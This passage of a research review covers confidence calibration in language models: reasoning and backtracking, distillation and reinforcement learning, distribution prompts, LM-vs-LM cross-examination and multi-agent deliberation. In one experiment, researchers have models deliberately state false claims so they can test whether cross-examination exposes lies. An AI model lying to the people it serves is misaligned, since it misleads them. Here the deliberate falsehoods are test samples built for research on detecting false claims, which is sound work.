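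A more serious problem is that the paper reports identical results, to three decimal places, for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode on all six question sets. At least one model's results are presumably a copying error. This matters because Qwen3 can run with its reasoning switched on or off, which allows a comparison without differences in training. A separate experiment tested Qwen3 with verbal labels and no percentages, and it avoids the duplication because it did not include QwQ. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.079 with reasoning on and 0.169 with it off, while AUROC was 0.778 with reasoning on and 0.673 with it off. Accuracy differed by less than three points.

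### Three tests of the cause

To test whether stated confidence becomes more accurate as reasoning proceeds, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and its confidence. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE fell by about 0.007 and its AUROC rose by about 0.008 with each further tenth, while accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The other reasoning models also improved steadily on nearly every measure. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

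Other researchers have compared confidence before and after reasoning, with mixed results. Training with *CALIBER* produced a model whose confidence rose more after reasoning on questions it answered correctly than on those it got wrong. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that on TriviaQA, confidence stated after solving was hardly better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was slightly worse. On logic questions, Claude's confidence was substantially less calibrated after solving.

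The researchers next removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. One edit removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. The researchers checked 100 examples of each edit and found 91 of the first and all 100 of the second satisfactory.

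| Reasoning left in place | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy stayed within one point in the first four rows. When the reasoning left out alternatives and backtracking, ECE was about as high as with no reasoning. Removing the explicit assessment of confidence made little difference, so thinking about the question seems to matter more than thinking about how certain one is.

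The effect of backtracking is probably smaller than a comparison with the first row suggests. GPT-4.1 received only the text before the assessment of confidence, so the second row is the closer baseline. Compared with that row, removing backtracking still raises ECE on TriviaQA from 0.063 to 0.161, but AUROC drops by only 0.03 there and rises slightly on NonambigQA. Backtracking therefore appears to reduce overconfidence more than it helps to pick out wrong answers. The edits also overlap, since in the example that Yoon and colleagues print, the version without backtracking has lost its hedges too. Hedges also kept confidence down, but AUROC was higher without them. On TriviaQA, the model without hedges chose almost only 95% or 65%, and it was usually right at 95% and wrong at 65%.

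In the last test, ordinary models received three worked examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. Calibration improved less for Qwen2.5 (ECE from 0.135 to 0.091) and LG's EXAONE-3.5 (0.118 to 0.096), but their AUROCs afterwards were similar to GLM-4's, at 0.784 and 0.798. GLM-4's initial ECE of 0.150 was measured with the answer and confidence given in separate turns. Its ECE was 0.084 when it gave both in a single turn, so the examples helped less than the fall from 0.150 suggests.

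This test shows that an ordinary model can state its confidence much more accurately without further training. It does not support the conference abstract's claim of "fully isolating slow thinking" as the source of the improvement, because the comparison prompt had no worked examples. Three examples of straightforward reasoning might also have helped.

### Whether backtracking changes confidence or reflects it

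Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found evidence of influence in the other direction too. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3 32B on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In about 87% of the chains of thought, the model proposed the same answer several times before stopping and never proposed a different one. So most of the backtracking was rechecking that did not change the answer, as in the Cleisthenes example.

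Cheng and colleagues asked a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 each time it proposed an answer. They averaged the model's internal values separately for high and low ratings, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the internal values raised the stated rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. In R1-Distill-Qwen, adding it also reduced the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 0.34, while subtracting it increased that probability by 0.40. When the researchers kept adding the difference from an answer proposal onwards, the three models proposed their answer about four fewer times on average and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens.

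The reverse adjustment had little effect on confidence. The researchers derived it from the difference between answers that the model went back over and answers it settled on. In R1-Distill-Qwen, it moved the confidence rating by about half a point between its two extremes, compared with six points for the first adjustment. Low confidence therefore seems to cause backtracking, at least in part. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, in which the written text changed the confidence, but it means that a model that often backtracks may simply have been unsure to begin with. In normal use, the rating correlates only weakly (0.15) with whether the model stopped at that answer.

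Visible doubt is not always informative either. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also handle images. Reasoning models corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for ordinary models, and expressed doubt several times as often. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o judged that the certainty expressed matched the strength of the reasoning in 66.1% of the reasoning models' chains and 67.9% of the ordinary models'.

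Nyandwi and colleagues also had one small reasoning model attempt each problem eight times. Attempts in which it corrected itself were 27 points more accurate than attempts at the same problem in which it did not. Expressing doubt made almost no difference (0.6 points). These results concern the wording of the reasoning, not a stated confidence level, and the models are much smaller than the ones Yoon and colleagues used. Still, the results suggest that training a model to sound hesitant is not enough.

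### How far the improvement depends on the test

The improvement in calibration depends on the format of the confidence score. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the ten labelled ranges with a plain number, reasoning models still had lower ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA. On NonambigQA, however, three of the four reasoning models had higher ECE. Two of those differences were tiny, but GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.306 against GLM-4's 0.217. The reasoning model had higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, so with a plain number, the advantage in ranking is more dependable than the advantage in calibration.

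Randomness in the output also affects the results. In the main runs, the model always chose its most probable next token, although developers usually recommend some randomness for reasoning models. With the recommended setting, R1-Distill-Qwen still had a much lower ECE than Qwen2.5, but its AUROC on TriviaQA was no better (0.767 versus 0.769).

The top-K prompt, which Xiong and colleagues recommended for ordinary models, did not close the gap in calibration. It raised GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.675 to 0.737 but worsened its ECE from 0.084 to 0.139.

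The reasoning models were still too confident. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated confidence below 55%, but answered only 49% of the NonambigQA questions correctly. Making the models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning did not reliably improve calibration, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the amount. They found that reasoning models' advantage grew with model size, but their main experiments cover only open models of about 32 billion parameters.

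### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Developers make reasoning models in two main ways. In distillation, they train a model to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chains of thought, and the training rewards those that reach a right answer. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Three of the models it tested share the Qwen2.5 base with 32 billion parameters: the ordinary model, R1-Distill-Qwen, and Skywork-OR1, which is the distilled model trained further with reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues tested the same three. The cells give accuracy, ECE and AUROC in that order.

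| Questions | Ordinary | Distilled | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.7% / 0.752 / 0.695 | 65.7% / 0.240 / 0.813 | 51.3% / 0.183 / 0.928 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.4% / 0.411 / 0.603 | 62.6% / 0.217 / 0.798 | 63.6% / 0.174 / 0.790 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 42.7% / 0.472 / 0.556 | 73.3% / 0.152 / 0.777 | 84.7% / 0.074 / 0.876 |
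| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 5.3% / 0.623 / 0.615 | 7.3% / 0.702 / 0.611 | 6.8% / 0.624 / 0.615 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 35.2% / 0.438 / 0.732 | 36.3% / 0.483 / 0.769 | 36.2% / 0.442 / 0.789 |

On AIME, the distilled model's ECE is 0.51 lower than the ordinary model's, but its accuracy is 56 points higher. The sum of accuracy and ECE rises from 0.85 to 0.90, so there is no sign that the model's stated confidence fell. Xiong and colleagues' results showed the same pattern for step-by-step prompts, except that here AUROC also improves.

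Reinforcement learning looks better by this test. The Skywork model got fewer AIME problems right than the distilled one but had a lower ECE, and the sum dropped to 0.70. On GPQA, ECE fell by 0.04 while accuracy changed by one point. Zeng and colleagues note that the benefit extends beyond the subjects used in training. DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems, had lower ECE than its distilled starting point on mathematics, science and logic.

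On factual questions, distillation made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning only brought it back to about where it started. The 14-billion-parameter models recovered even less, with an ECE on SimpleQA of 0.625 for the ordinary model, 0.719 after distillation and 0.705 after reinforcement learning. This appears to contradict Yoon and colleagues, who found R1-Distill-Qwen better calibrated than Qwen2.5 on trivia. Part of the difference is probably due to how the models were asked to state their confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a plain percentage, and when Yoon and colleagues used plain numbers, they found no calibration advantage for R1-Distill-Qwen on NonambigQA. SimpleQA is also far harder than TriviaQA.

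The reasoning models also declined fewer questions. Over the two factual sets, the 32-billion-parameter ordinary model left 2,492 questions unanswered, the distilled model 76 and the Skywork model 63. Of the questions that the ordinary model declined, the distilled model answered only 3.7% correctly, and its ECE of 0.717 on them implies an average confidence of about 75%. These extra attempts explain only part of the distilled model's worse calibration, because on questions that all three models attempted, its ECE was still 0.640, against 0.591 for the ordinary model at equal accuracy.

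DeepSeek's much larger models did not show this loss. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.299 on FreshQA, compared with 0.356 for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, and their accuracy was almost the same. Zeng and colleagues conclude that both size and reinforcement learning matter, but they had no distilled model of that size, so they can't separate the two effects.

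### Questions with a known probability

Commercial models show a similar advantage in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which covers five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six chat models. Across its question sets, the 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The clearest comparison comes from a new test called LifeEval. It gives the model a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers can check each stated probability directly, and they can make the task harder by narrowing the range.

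The two groups guessed about equally well. Reasoning models' guesses had an average 54.2% chance of being within range, and chat models' guesses had a 52.8% chance. But reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5% and had an ECE of 0.037, while chat models stated 66.5% and had an ECE of 0.150. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Both groups became more overconfident as the task got harder, but the increase was more than four times as steep for chat models.

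The chat group includes some small and older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a closer match. Their guesses were about equally good, but their ECEs were 0.124 and 0.031 respectively. A larger reservation is that a model can work out the answer to a LifeEval question from published statistics, which it may have seen in training. The result shows that reasoning helps a model estimate a probability about the world, which is a different skill from noticing that it has misremembered a date or misread a problem.

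### A probability for every candidate answer

If considering alternatives makes stated confidence more accurate, a prompt might simply require it. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models reason step by step, list the possible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 1. On open questions, the list had to include "None of the above" to cover answers the model had not thought of. They took the most probable candidate as the model's answer. They compared this method with asking for a single stated confidence and with a top-K prompt for two guesses, whose probabilities need not add up to 1. The table's cells give ECE and AUROC, averaged over three multiple-choice datasets or two open-question ones.

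| Model and questions | One number | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 / 0.648 | 0.178 / 0.734 | 0.136 / 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 / 0.679 | 0.186 / 0.705 | 0.100 / 0.718 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 / 0.658 | 0.393 / 0.655 | 0.202 / 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 / 0.645 | 0.570 / 0.640 | 0.331 / 0.681 |

Accuracy differed by less than three points within each row, so the confidence scores themselves improved. Calibration improved much more than ranking, especially for the small model.

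Some of the improvement comes from simply making the probabilities add up to 1. When the researchers dropped that requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When they then rescaled the probabilities themselves, it fell to 0.109, lower than when the model had to make them add up. On open questions, however, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.674 after rescaling, compared with 0.718 when the model had to make the probabilities add up, so weighing the candidates itself did help the model rank its answers there.

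The method fails where alternatives are hard to name. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-4B did better with a single number (ECE 0.239, AUROC 0.741) than with a distribution (0.305 and 0.653), and its accuracy was six points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a calculation leads to one result and leaves few plausible rivals to list. Further training largely solved the problem. For an answer with confidence *c* and outcome *y*, the training reward was

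$$r = y - (c - y)^2,$$

which pays for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. After this training, the distribution prompt reached an ECE of 0.205 and an AUROC of 0.775 on the same problems.

Wang and colleagues also remark that long reasoning by itself usually made confidence scores worse, which would count against Yoon and colleagues. But their results are more mixed when the model states a single number. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had a lower ECE than the ordinary version on all five question sets, with accuracy at most three points higher, but its AUROC was lower on four of them. The distribution prompt also helped the reasoning version, lowering its average ECE from 0.412 to 0.262 and raising its AUROC from 0.643 to 0.691. The prompt lowered GPT-5-mini's average ECE from 0.154 to 0.104, so even models trained to reason at length benefit from having to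 put a number on each alternative.

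## The view that cross-examination exposes false answers

Yoon and colleagues found that a model's confidence becomes more accurate when the model questions its own steps. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had a second model ask the questions. They borrowed the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions a witness in the hope that the answers will contradict the testimony. They assume that a false claim is likely to contradict other things the same model says. If so, an examiner can find errors without consulting any outside source.

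### How an examination runs

The examiner is a model that questions the examinee, the model that made the claim. They can be the same model with different prompts. The examination has three stages.

1. **Setup.** The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it. GPT-3's prompt asks it to imagine proving the claim wrong, while ChatGPT's asks it to verify the claim through short background questions. The examinee answers them one at a time.
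2. **Follow-up questions.** The examiner reads the answers and says whether it has more questions. If it does, it writes them and the examinee answers. This repeats until the examiner has no more questions or reaches a limit of five turns.
3. **Verdict.** The examiner says whether the claim is correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the researchers count the claim as rejected.

The first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper, from May 2023, takes as an example the claim that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has any link with marriage, and which other gods do. The examinee instead names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the claim.

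The examiner's first question in that example repeats the original question, so simply asking twice might have exposed the error. The version published in December has a better example of what questioning can add. The claim is that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard, and the examiner asks five questions, none of which is who the first bearded emperor was. The examinee says that emperors did not commonly wear beards and that no known record or painting shows Augustus with one. The examiner rejects the claim on those grounds.

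Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations to see what the examiners asked. About 60% included a question that restated the claim. The examiners also tested implications, such as by asking whether Ben Affleck is known for directing films when the claim was that he directed *The Town*. ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about 75% of cases and GPT-3 in 10%, which may be why ChatGPT was the better examiner. In about 30% of cases, the examiner asked for outside evidence, which the examinee could supply only from memory.

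### Results on four sets of questions

The researchers drew 1,000 questions each from LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and PopQA. LAMA has factual statements with a blank to fill in, NQ has questions from real users, and PopQA has questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The examinee phrased each answer as a claim. The researchers marked a claim as right if it contained the reference answer, then checked the remaining claims by hand and removed unclear ones.

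They tested three pairings: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) examining itself, GPT-3 examining itself, and ChatGPT examining LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta. LLaMA-7B did not work well as an examiner.

Precision here is the share of rejected claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

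One baseline was to ask the model whether it was sure of its claim. Another was to tell it to answer "I don't know" if it was unsure. Two more, used only for GPT-3 and LLaMA-7B, were a prompt with examples of questions to answer and questions to decline, and a cut-off on the answer's token probability. The table gives F1 scores for ChatGPT examining itself and for a rule that rejects every claim. The second score can be calculated from the share of false claims.

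| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 38.6 | 29.2 | 43.3 | 49.1 |
| "I don't know" | 50.7 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Reject every claim | 32.1 | 37.1 | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| One examination | 76.7 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| Majority of three examinations | 80.8 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 85.4 |

Two F1 scores in the table differ from those in the paper, which gives 63.9 for "Are you sure?" on PopQA and 77.7 for one examination on NQ. Neither score matches the precision and recall printed beside it, so the table uses the F1 calculated from those values.

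Cross-examination beat the baselines in every pairing of models and on every dataset, mostly because it had higher recall. On PopQA, ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about only 36% of its false claims, while three cross-examinations exposed 84% of them.

The comparison of 85.4 with 65.2 on PopQA still makes the method look better than it is. F1 does not count true claims that are correctly accepted, and more than half of ChatGPT's claims there were false, so rejecting everything would have scored 70.5, above both baselines. LLaMA-7B got only 24.9% of PopQA right, so rejecting all its claims would have scored 85.8, more than the 82.5 that ChatGPT achieved by examining it. The results on LAMA and TriviaQA are stronger evidence, because most claims there were true and rejecting everything would score badly.

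None of the baselines used agreement among repeated answers, which Xiong and colleagues found effective, or a confidence percentage stated by the model. The experiment shows that cross-examination beats asking a model once whether it is sure, but it does not show whether cross-examination beats asking the original question several times.

### From a verdict to a confidence score

The method returns a verdict without a probability, although Cohen and colleagues suggest that others could extend it to give one. The simplest way is to measure how often accepted and rejected claims are right. On PopQA, ChatGPT was right 45.6% of the time, so about 544 of 1,000 claims were false. With three examinations, recall was 84% and precision was 87%. The examiner therefore rejected about 0.84 × 544 = 457 false claims, out of about 457 / 0.87 = 525 rejections. The other counts follow by subtraction.

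| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 388 | 68 | 456 |
| False claims | 87 | 457 | 544 |
| Total | 475 | 525 | 1,000 |

Of the 475 accepted claims, 388 (82%) were right, and of the 525 rejected claims, 68 (13%) were right. A user could therefore assign a confidence of 0.82 that a claim is right when the verdict is "correct" and 0.13 when it is "incorrect". The calibration error on these claims would be zero, but only because the two confidences were calculated from the same claims.

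For a score with two values, AUROC is the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected, here (0.85 + 0.84) / 2, or about 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.62 for "Are you sure?" and 0.65 for "I don't know", so cross-examination also leads on a measure that does not reward rejecting every claim. Its Brier score would be about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every claim.

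These values do not carry over to other models or questions. If *a* is the examinee's accuracy, *s* the share of true claims that the examiner accepts and *r* its recall, then

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a\,s}{a\,s + (1-a)(1-r)}.$$

The table applies the conversion to six of the twelve combinations of pairing and dataset, with three examinations each.

| Examiner and examinee | Questions | Examinee's accuracy | Right if accepted | Right if rejected | AUROC |
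|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ChatGPT | TriviaQA | 77% | 94% | 16% | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT, ChatGPT | PopQA | 46% | 82% | 13% | 0.85 |
| GPT-3, GPT-3 | TriviaQA | 74% | 90% | 17% | 0.84 |
| GPT-3, GPT-3 | PopQA | 44% | 69% | 18% | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, LLaMA-7B | TriviaQA | 48% | 76% | 20% | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT, LLaMA-7B | PopQA | 25% | 50% | 12% | 0.73 |

Claims judged "correct" after cross-examination were true 94% of the time in one setting and 50% of the time in another. The second setting, shown in the last row, still had an F1 of 82.5, among the highest in the study.

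More accurate examinees cause the opposite problem. If a model got 90% of its answers right and the examiner kept the rates it had for ChatGPT on PopQA, 98% of accepted claims would be right. But 62% of rejected claims would also be right, so most rejections would be false alarms. Anyone who wants to use the verdict as a probability needs answers from the same model on similar questions, marked right or wrong.

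The two-value score is also coarser than it needs to be. Three examinations can give zero to three acceptances, enough for a four-level score, but Cohen and colleagues report only the majority. They also count missing verdicts as rejections. ChatGPT reached no clear verdict in 14.8% of its examinations of itself and rejected about a third of claims overall, so nearly half of its rejections may have been cases of indecision. A middle score would suit those claims better. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that scores the model's replies to follow-up questions about whether an answer is correct, with 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect", and combines the result with agreement among repeated answers. Those values are conventions and would need the same check against marked answers.

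### What the follow-up questions add

Cohen and colleagues tested the method without its second stage, the follow-up questions, and concluded that these questions are important. For GPT-3 on NQ, they report that F1 dropped from 78.0 to 68.3. But 78.0 is the score for a majority of three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, almost the same as the version without them.

The paper does not report how many examinations the version without follow-ups used. It probably used one, because the three examinations behind a majority vote differ only through randomness in the follow-up questions, and without those questions they would presumably be identical. The fair comparison is therefore with a single examination, as in this table of F1 averaged over the four datasets.

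| Examiner and examinee | No follow-ups | One full examination | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ChatGPT | 75.4 | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| GPT-3, GPT-3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 77.7 |
| ChatGPT, LLaMA-7B | 73.6 | 74.7 | 79.5 |

Follow-up questions added between one and two points, while repeating the examination and voting on the results added five or six. The follow-ups may still matter if they are what makes the three examinations differ, but varying the opening questions, which the researchers did not try, might work equally well.

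*Cross-Examiner* (2025) had people rate follow-up questions meant to expose inconsistencies in a model's explanations, and found that quality fell as the number of questions grew. For the best method that used only a language model, less than half of the usable questions received high ratings. The two best methods overall added symbolic processing, and more than 55% of their usable questions got top marks from at least two raters.

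It is also unclear how much the verdict depends on the examination. Before any questioning, an examiner may already be able to answer the question correctly or rate the claim implausible. The published version of the paper acknowledges that this needs further analysis. The experiments lack a control in which the examiner gives its verdict without asking questions, much as in Xiong and colleagues' self-probing. The "Are you sure?" prompt is close to this control, but it addresses the model as the claim's author, which encourages leniency. The doubt is greatest when ChatGPT examines LLaMA-7B, because ChatGPT answered 45.6% of PopQA correctly, compared with LLaMA's 24.9%, and could have recognised many errors without the examination.

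Cross-examination also requires many model calls. When ChatGPT examined ChatGPT, it asked seven questions on average. If the examinee answers each question separately, one examination takes about 13 calls, and a majority vote over three examinations takes roughly 40. By comparison, Xiong and colleagues used five calls to get five answers.

### False claims that agree with one another

The method depends on a false claim contradicting the model's other answers, so it fails when the model's errors are consistent with each other. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT claims that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, it answers that the shape has eight triangular faces, 12 edges and eight vertices, each joining three edges. The examiner accepts the false vertex count.

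It is hard to find the error in those answers by simple counting. Eight triangles have 24 sides, which join in pairs to make 12 edges, and eight vertices with three edges each also give 12. The contradiction appears only with Euler's formula, which requires vertices minus edges plus faces to equal 2 for such a solid. Here the result is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. But the examiner missed an easier clue when the examinee said that some of the vertices lie at the centres of the faces.

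Cohen and colleagues read the 96 examinations, and their results suggest that examinations usually fail this way. The examinee gave at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with about half of the cases where it caught a false claim. Wrong answers can also discredit a true claim, and they occurred in 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim. These percentages come from small groups, since the sample had 48 failed examinations.

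A second experiment shows how much easier the task is when the model has the right answer available. The researchers told ChatGPT and GPT-3 to answer the questions wrongly, then examined the resulting claims, such as "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica". The table gives the percentage of false claims that ChatGPT rejected by majority vote.

| False claims | LAMA | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA |
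|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made on purpose | 87.1 | 98.6 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Made in error | 75.8 | 80.8 | 76.1 | 84.0 |

Part of the difference arises because some of the deliberate falsehoods are absurd. But a model that lies on request can still give the correct facts when the examiner asks for them, while a mistaken model may repeat its mistake. The courtroom comparison fails here because cross-examination is better suited to a lying witness than to a sincere one who is wrong.

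Comparing repeated answers has the same weakness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) studied consistent errors, which a model repeats in all 15 further attempts. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made fewer errors of other kinds, but consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a score based on agreement among answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. Asking the model to judge its own answer did somewhat better on consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes more generally that detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness.

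Cross-examination might catch some of these errors because, as the Augustus example suggests, a model can consistently repeat a false statement and still be right about related facts. Tan and colleagues did not test this, but they found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. This is a reason to choose an examiner from another model family.

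As another remedy, Cohen and colleagues gave the examinee, GPT-3, three Wikipedia passages per question. Its accuracy on NQ rose from 50.1% to 66.4%, and the examiner's precision from 79.3% to 87.5%, but the examiner's recall slipped from 76.8% to 75.7%. The passages thus seem to have helped the examinee support true claims, while the examiner still missed about a quarter of the remaining false ones.

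### Methods that return a graded score

Later researchers kept the idea of asking related questions but replaced the examiner's verdict with a score. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of questions. A program picks out the names, numbers and other key facts in a sentence, and a small model writes a question about each. A language model answers the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini checks whether each answer matches the original fact. A fact fails if the answer doesn't match, and it can also fail if token probabilities show that the language model was nearly as likely to give another answer. The sentence's score is the share of its facts that fail.

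Gupta and colleagues give the example "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006". Its three key facts are the country, the competition and the list of years. Only the list fails, because the model now gives 2022 as the last year. If the other two facts pass the second test, the score is 1/3. The score measures how much of the sentence is doubtful. Gupta and colleagues describe it as the probability that the sentence is false, but this sentence is certainly false, so that probability would be 1.

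Gupta and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three sets of questions and one of biographies. The strongest alternative has a model compare the text with several newly generated versions. Against it, the method did better in three of eight comparisons, equally well in one and worse in four, including both comparisons on biographies. Its main advantage is needing fewer model calls, but the second test requires token probabilities, which many developers withhold. Gupta and colleagues cite cross-examination but did not include it in their comparison.

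Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, have five copies of one model answer different questions that all require the same piece of knowledge. The copies then compare answers in pairs and may keep or revise their own. They stop when all agree, when none has changed its answer for two rounds, or when they reach a limit. Copies that change their answers often count for less. If there are *R* rounds and copy *j* changes its answer in $r_j$ of them, its weight is

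$$w_j = \frac{R - r_j + 1}{\sum_i (R - r_i + 1)}.$$

An answer's probability is the sum of the weights of the copies that give it as their final answer. Suppose that after three rounds, four copies that never changed their answer give A, and one that changed its answer twice gives B. A's probability is then 16/18, or 0.89, where a plain count would give 0.80. The final uncertainty score is the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero when all copies agree and grows as their answers spread out.

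This comparison used agreement among five repeated answers as a baseline, which Cohen and colleagues had left out. The table gives AUROC, and each row uses the best of five ways of scoring the repeats.

| Model | Questions | Five repeated answers | Five questions with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | PopQA, less popular subjects | 0.887 | 0.947 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | All five sets | 0.792 | 0.833 |
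| Llama 3 70B | PopQA, less popular subjects | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | All five sets | 0.694 | 0.713 |

Feng and colleagues call their method better calibrated, but AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. The gain is moderate for Claude and small for Llama, and the method uses more calls than repeating the question five times. The exchanges between copies did help. When Claude only answered five different questions and compared the results, it declined 34% of the questions and got 86% of the rest right. With the exchanges, it declined 22% and got 88% of the rest right. Some of that gain comes from better answers, since the exchanges fully corrected 18% of Claude's wrong ones.

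The method also has a version of the octahedron problem. In a sample of 50 questions that the model could not answer, the copies still disagreed at the end 36% of the time and settled on "I don't know" 54% of the time. In the remaining 10%, they all agreed on a wrong answer, so the score would show no uncertainty.

The more recent *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also uses a separate judge, but adds a numerical confidence score. The model answers questions about medical images and gives this score under a prompt that sets a penalty for errors. A series of prompts modelled on criminal interrogation then challenges the answer, and a second model, in the role of an expert, makes the final assessment.

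## The view that discussion among several models corrects confidence

In a discussion, unlike a cross-examination, every model answers the question, reads the others' reasons and restates its own confidence. Supporters point to how people adjust their confidence in groups, where they have reason to be less sure if informed colleagues disagree and more sure if their answer survives objections. *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in Collaborative Calibration, a method for producing confidence scores.

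### How Collaborative Calibration works

The method has two stages. In the first, six "expert agents" answer a question separately. Each agent is a model with its own prompt and sometimes a tool. The agents run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and a model from the Canadian company Cohere. Of the four kinds of agent, one reasons step by step, one writes a program to calculate the answer, one breaks the question into parts and searches the web, and one writes out background knowledge before answering.

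The method chooses among these agents by testing them on practice questions with known answers. For each question, an agent scores its stated confidence if it is right, the negative of that confidence if it is wrong, and zero if it declines to answer. An agent that is right at 0.9, wrong at 0.8 and declines a third question averages (0.9 − 0.8 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03. The method drops agents that average below 0.2 and gives more of the six places to those with higher averages. In the experiments, it picked the reasoning and programming agents for arithmetic, and the reasoning and background-knowledge agents for other questions.

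GPT-3.5 then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose the question is which element takes its name from the Greek word for "new". Four agents answer neon, with an average confidence of 0.8, and two answer krypton, with an average of 0.6. Both answers go to the second stage, where six new agents discuss them.

1. **Assigned arguments.** Four agents have to argue for neon and two for krypton, in at most three sentences each.
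2. **Peer ratings.** The agents rate each argument's consistency, clarity and conciseness, from "bad" to "excellent". They also list the facts it relies on and look up doubtful ones with a web search.
3. **Revised answers.** Each agent reads one argument for its answer and one against it, along with their ratings and the number of agents on each side. It then gives a final answer and explains whether its confidence should change.
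4. **Revised confidence.** In a separate request, each agent states a final confidence between 0 and 1. The most common answer becomes the group's answer, and the group's confidence is an average of the individual ones.

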